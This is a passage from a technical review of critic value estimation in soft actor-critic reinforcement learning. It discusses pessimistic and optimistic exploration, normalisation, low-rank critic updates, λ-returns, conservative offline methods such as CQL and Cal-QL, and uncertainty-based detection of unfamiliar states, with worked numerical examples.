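where $\beta$ sets the amount of pessimism. The actor also maximises $\mu - \beta\sigma$ plus the entropy bonus. Özalp argues that $\sigma$ captures variation caused by the changing policy as well as by the environment, and that this variation is a major source of overestimation.

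Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 60 or one worth 100. The target varies by about 20 around its mean, so with $\beta = 0.25$ STAC subtracts about 5, even if the agent has taken the action a million times. An action with one recorded outcome and a steady target can have a $\sigma$ close to zero. So the penalty doesn't necessarily rise in rarely visited states, and for an unrecorded action $\sigma$ is itself an extrapolation. This is partly deliberate, since Özalp thinks agents should visit unfamiliar states and actions rather than avoid them.

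Özalp proves that, under certain assumptions, the penalty prevents overestimation if $\beta$ is at least $\sigma/(2\tilde\alpha)$ at every state-action pair. Here $\tilde\alpha$ is at least the temperature and shrinks as the policy exploits the critic more fully. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\tilde\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta$ would have to be at least 25, but the experiments used values up to 0.5. Özalp also measures overestimation relative to the critic's mean, so the proof doesn't cover extrapolation error in the mean itself.

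In the experiments, the best amount of pessimism varied widely between tasks. The table shows final scores for four of the nine.

| Task | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.125$ | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.375$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| Cheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| Lunar lander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

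Özalp also compared the critic's estimates with discounted returns during test episodes. Higher $\beta$ lowered the estimates relative to the returns, and scores were worse when estimates were too high or far too low. This comparison measures calibration on the policy's normal runs, although the test policy acted without randomness. It doesn't directly measure calibration in rarely visited states.

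STAC scored higher than SAC on six of the nine tasks. On eight, it also beat a version that had two such critics and used the lower of their estimates, as SAC does. But Özalp had chosen STAC's $\beta$ and *dropout* settings separately for each task (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting), so the comparison doesn't show that randomness is generally a better basis for pessimism than disagreement between critics.

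### Optimistic exploration

Pessimistic value estimates can preserve the errors they are meant to prevent. Ciosek and colleagues describe a policy that concentrates on the action where the lower of two critics' estimates peaks. If the peak is false, the agent has to try actions further away to find out, but the policy has become too narrow to select them. They call this *pessimistic underexploration*. SAC's entropy bonus keeps some randomness in the policy, but doesn't direct it towards the actions whose value estimates are most uncertain.

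Their method, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), uses one policy to collect data and another to learn. The learning policy follows a pessimistic estimate, as in SAC. For exploration, the program computes an optimistic one:

$$Q_{\mathrm{UB}} = \mu_Q + \beta_{\mathrm{UB}}\,\sigma_Q.$$

At each state it finds the direction $g$ in which a change of action raises $Q_{\mathrm{UB}}$ fastest. It then moves the mean of the learning policy's action distribution from $\mu_T$ to

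$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}}{\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma\, g}}\;\Sigma\, g,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the distribution, which stays the same, and $\delta$ limits the size of the move. The optimistic estimate never enters a critic target, so it can affect the critic only through the data that the agent collects.

Suppose each unit the action moves to the right lowers the critics' average by 1 and increases half the gap between them by 1. The lower estimate then falls by 2 per unit, so the learning policy moves left. With $\beta_{\mathrm{UB}} = 4.66$, the setting used in the main tests, the optimistic estimate rises by 3.66 per unit, so the agent explores to the right. The result of the new action then goes into the buffer and can correct the critics.

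The main setting of $\sqrt{2\delta} = 6.86$ lets the mean of a one-dimensional policy move by almost seven standard deviations, measured before SAC squeezes the action into its allowed range.

OAC did clearly better than SAC on the humanoid, for which Ciosek and colleagues had not tuned the settings. With four updates per environment step, OAC averaged 5,033 points and SAC 4,586, with 90% confidence intervals of ±147 and ±117. Ciosek and colleagues updated OAC's target networks at a slightly different rate from SAC's. OAC was somewhat better on the ant and about equal on the walker, and results on the cheetah varied too much to draw a conclusion. Using the pessimistic estimate to choose the direction of exploration gave worse results on the humanoid but made little or no difference elsewhere.

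These tests measured returns, not calibration. Ciosek and colleagues also plotted the critic and policy at six states from SAC's training on the ant. One plot showed a narrow policy at a peak of the lower estimate, but they didn't plot the true values, so the peak could have been real.

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) can collect data on unfamiliar actions in states the agent already visits. It reaches states that are found only in the replay buffer, or that have never been seen, only if one of those actions happens to lead there. It also adds no extra incentive to explore where both critics are wrong but agree.

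### Normalisation and network resets

Normalising the critic's features limits how large its value estimates can grow. Suppose the critic's output is $Q = w^\top h$, where $h$ contains the features in its last hidden layer and $w$ the output weights. If the network always scales $h$ to length 1, then $|Q|$ cannot exceed the length of $w$, even for an input unlike anything in the buffer. Hussing and colleagues used this scaling to make SAC learn at high update-to-data ratios, including on the simulated dog tasks.

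But limiting a value's size doesn't make it correct. If $w$ has length 500, the critic can still output 450 for a posture worth 50. Scaling $h$ also discards its original length, which might have differed between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* describes several related designs, including CrossQ, which normalises features using statistics from the training batch, and SimbaV2, which keeps features and weight vectors at a fixed length. According to the paper, CrossQ learns faster from the same amount of experience, and SimbaV2 makes training large critics more stable. Neither benefit shows that values are accurate in states outside the buffer.

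A *network reset* periodically replaces some or all of the learned weights with new random ones but keeps the replay buffer. This clears the critic's runaway value estimates, and the critic then relearns from the stored transitions. For states that the current policy no longer visits but the buffer still holds, it relearns from the same old outcomes. If the buffer has evicted a region's transitions, a full reset also erases what the network had retained about that region. The usual evidence for resets is higher return when the agent makes many updates per environment step, but return doesn't measure the critic's calibration in rarely visited states.

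### Low-rank critic updates

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* restricts how the critic can learn. It gives each large weight matrix $W_0$ in the critic's main layers random values, freezes it, and trains only a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

The matrix $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where the *rank* $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, a rank of 96 leaves about 490,000 numbers to train instead of 4.2 million.

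A small test with known values shows why restricting the critic to a low-rank network might help. In a chain of 15 states, the critic had to evaluate a policy that always moved right, using data from random moves. The unrestricted network had the lowest error when trained directly on the true values. With bootstrapped targets from 500 stored transitions, low-rank networks did better, and rank 1 did best. The restriction therefore seems to reduce harmful fitting to wrong targets. The test measures value error directly, but it weights states by how often the evaluated policy visits them, so errors in rarely visited states count for less.

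Low-rank training had the best or nearly the best return on most of 13 simulated robot tasks. The researchers used SAC for some tasks and a variant of TD3 for others. They also measured Bellman error on held-out transitions in two tasks. Low-rank training had the lowest error and the highest return in the one where a simulated dog runs. In the other, where a humanoid robot crosses rough ground, low-rank training had the highest return but not the lowest error. The held-out transitions came from replay data, so the test doesn't show how the critic extrapolates beyond that data. The researchers also didn't compare the critic's estimates with simulated returns in this test.

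A low-rank correction can make some wrong generalisation unavoidable. With $r = 1$, the correction to a layer depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs. If a familiar and an unfamiliar posture give the same sum, the layer's output changes by the same amount for both, even if their true values changed by different amounts.

### Multi-step returns from replay

Kleuker and colleagues also tested critic targets that contain several recorded rewards instead of one. The soft *$\lambda$-return* mixes targets of different lengths:

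$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}Q(s_{t+1},a) + \alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_{t+1})) + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\Big].$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the ordinary one-step target, apart from the minimum of two critics. Larger values of $\lambda$ put more weight on recorded rewards. Suppose the critic is too high by the same amount everywhere and the recorded segments are long. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a full round of fitting keeps 99% of the error with one-step targets. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it keeps about 91%, so the error halves in about 7 rounds instead of 69.

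Longer targets also add bias because they include rewards from older policies' later actions. Suppose an older humanoid policy fell ten steps after entering a posture, having earned 5 points per step, while the current policy could run from there indefinitely. The recorded discounted return is about 48 and the correct value is 500, so long targets pull the estimate down. This bias is likely to be largest in states that appear only in the replay buffer.

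Some methods reduce the bias by giving less weight to actions the current policy is unlikely to take, but Kleuker and colleagues left it uncorrected. They drew segments of 32 to 256 steps from the buffer and used values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.95. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, the uncorrected version outperformed SAC across the settings they tried, and it had the highest peak score of all the methods on five of them. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, it did not clearly improve on SAC.

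The reason for the improvement is uncertain. Neither larger values of $\lambda$ nor longer segments helped within the tested ranges. With 32-step segments, training on replayed data worked better than training on new data from the current policy, but the replay version also used larger batches and a different update schedule. Kleuker and colleagues therefore credit the combination rather than any single part. They compared returns but didn't check the critic's estimates against simulated returns, so it is unknown whether the critic became better calibrated.

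### Conservative values and the move to online training

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset. The agent can't test overrated actions, so conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method, lowers their values directly. One version adds a penalty to the usual critic loss $J_Q$:

$$J_{\mathrm{CQL}} = J_Q + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

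The first term in the brackets lowers the values of actions that the current policy prefers, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. The weight $\eta$ sets the strength of both effects. If the policy chooses actions as often as they occur in the data, the two terms cancel. Another common version replaces the first term with a soft maximum over all actions, which lowers the highest estimates most.

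In states that the dataset contains, CQL makes unrecorded actions less attractive. It has no term for states outside the dataset.

Low value estimates can make the policy worse when the agent starts learning online. Suppose a good action is worth 80 but CQL estimates it at 30. The agent tries a poor action, worth 45, and the critic learns its value correctly. The poor action now looks better, so the policy switches to it. In experiments reported with Cal-QL, a modification of CQL, CQL's average values rose sharply early in online training while its success rate fell.

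Cal-QL puts a floor under the lowering term:

$$J_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}QL}} = J_Q + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\{Q_\theta(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of a reference policy $\mu$, estimated from recorded returns. The reference policy is usually the one that collected the data. Once an estimate falls below $V^\mu(s)$, the first term stops lowering it. If the reference policy is worth 60 in the example, the good action should keep a value of about 60 or more, and the action worth 45 no longer looks better, though an action worth 70 still could.

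Cal-QL calls a critic "calibrated" if its average value for the learned policy is at least the reference policy's true value. A calibrated critic in the sense used for SAC above must instead match the current policy's return. If the current policy is worth 80 and the reference policy 60, estimates of 60 and 300 both meet Cal-QL's condition, although one is 20 too low and the other 220 too high. This lower bound also requires recorded returns, so it gives no direct protection in unseen states.

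Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested how an offline critic affects a policy in unfamiliar states. They trained agents on data from a moderately good hopper policy, then froze the critic and updated only the actor, using states from a random policy's data. Performance fell below its offline level with a version of SAC that also imitates recorded actions, and it also declined with CQL.

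The critic was frozen, so its existing values were enough to cause the damage. But Yu and Zhang measured scores rather than errors in those values. Even a correct critic might have harmed the policy, because training only on the random policy's states can change how a shared network acts in familiar states.

Their remedy discards the offline critic and builds a new one from the offline policy $\pi_0$:

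$$Q(s,a) = \log\pi_0(a|s) + Z(s).$$

The method fits $Z(s)$ to the offline data. At a temperature of 1, the best policy for the resulting values is exactly the offline policy $\pi_0$, in unfamiliar states as well as familiar ones. During online training, a network that also takes the action as input replaces $Z$, so the policy can improve. In the actor-only test on the hopper, the method prevented the decline for the SAC version and slowed it for CQL. The new critic protects the offline policy from sudden changes, but it ranks actions in an unfamiliar state only as well as that policy does.

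### Detecting unfamiliar states by uncertainty

If a critic's values can't be made reliable everywhere, a program could try to detect where they are unreliable, then slow a robot down or hand control to a safer policy. One simple signal of unreliability is disagreement between critics. Another is how much one network's outputs vary when dropout switches off different parts of it.

Disagreement between two critics is a weak sign that a state is unfamiliar, even under ideal conditions. Suppose the critics' errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 5 in familiar states and 20 in unfamiliar ones. The program flags a state when the two estimates differ by more than a fixed threshold. The table shows the calculated share of unfamiliar states it would flag.

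| Number of critics | 5% false alarms in familiar states | 0.1% false alarms in familiar states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 50 false alarms in a normal run of 1,000 steps, so the right-hand column is more realistic for a robot. Ten critics do far better in this calculation because their spread varies less by chance. But in practice, a state where all ten agree on a wrong value would raise no alarm. Yu and Zhang note that it is generally hard to get well-calibrated uncertainty estimates from deep networks.

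STAC's standard deviation would be a poor detector of unfamiliar states because it measures randomness in targets. It could be high in a familiar state with variable outcomes and low in an unfamiliar one with a steady target. OAC's better return on the humanoid suggests that disagreement between critics can usefully guide exploration, but Ciosek and colleagues didn't test whether it identifies unfamiliar states.

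Robustness tests also don't measure whether an agent can identify unfamiliar states, because it can score well without recognising that anything has changed. Neo and Chen (2023) point out in *DSAC-C* that agents lack this ability. They trained a version of SAC for discrete actions with additional constraints derived from its critic, then tested it on Atari games with effects such as snow, rain or fog on the screen. They report better performance in both the normal and the altered games.

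SAC humanoids kept running in 62% of the states they took over from other SAC agents, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar posture would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. Researchers could test a detector more fully with relay evaluation, by recording critic disagreement in an agent's own states and in other agents' states. They could then check separately how well that disagreement predicts whether a state is unfamiliar, how far the critic's estimate is from simulated returns, and whether the agent falls.
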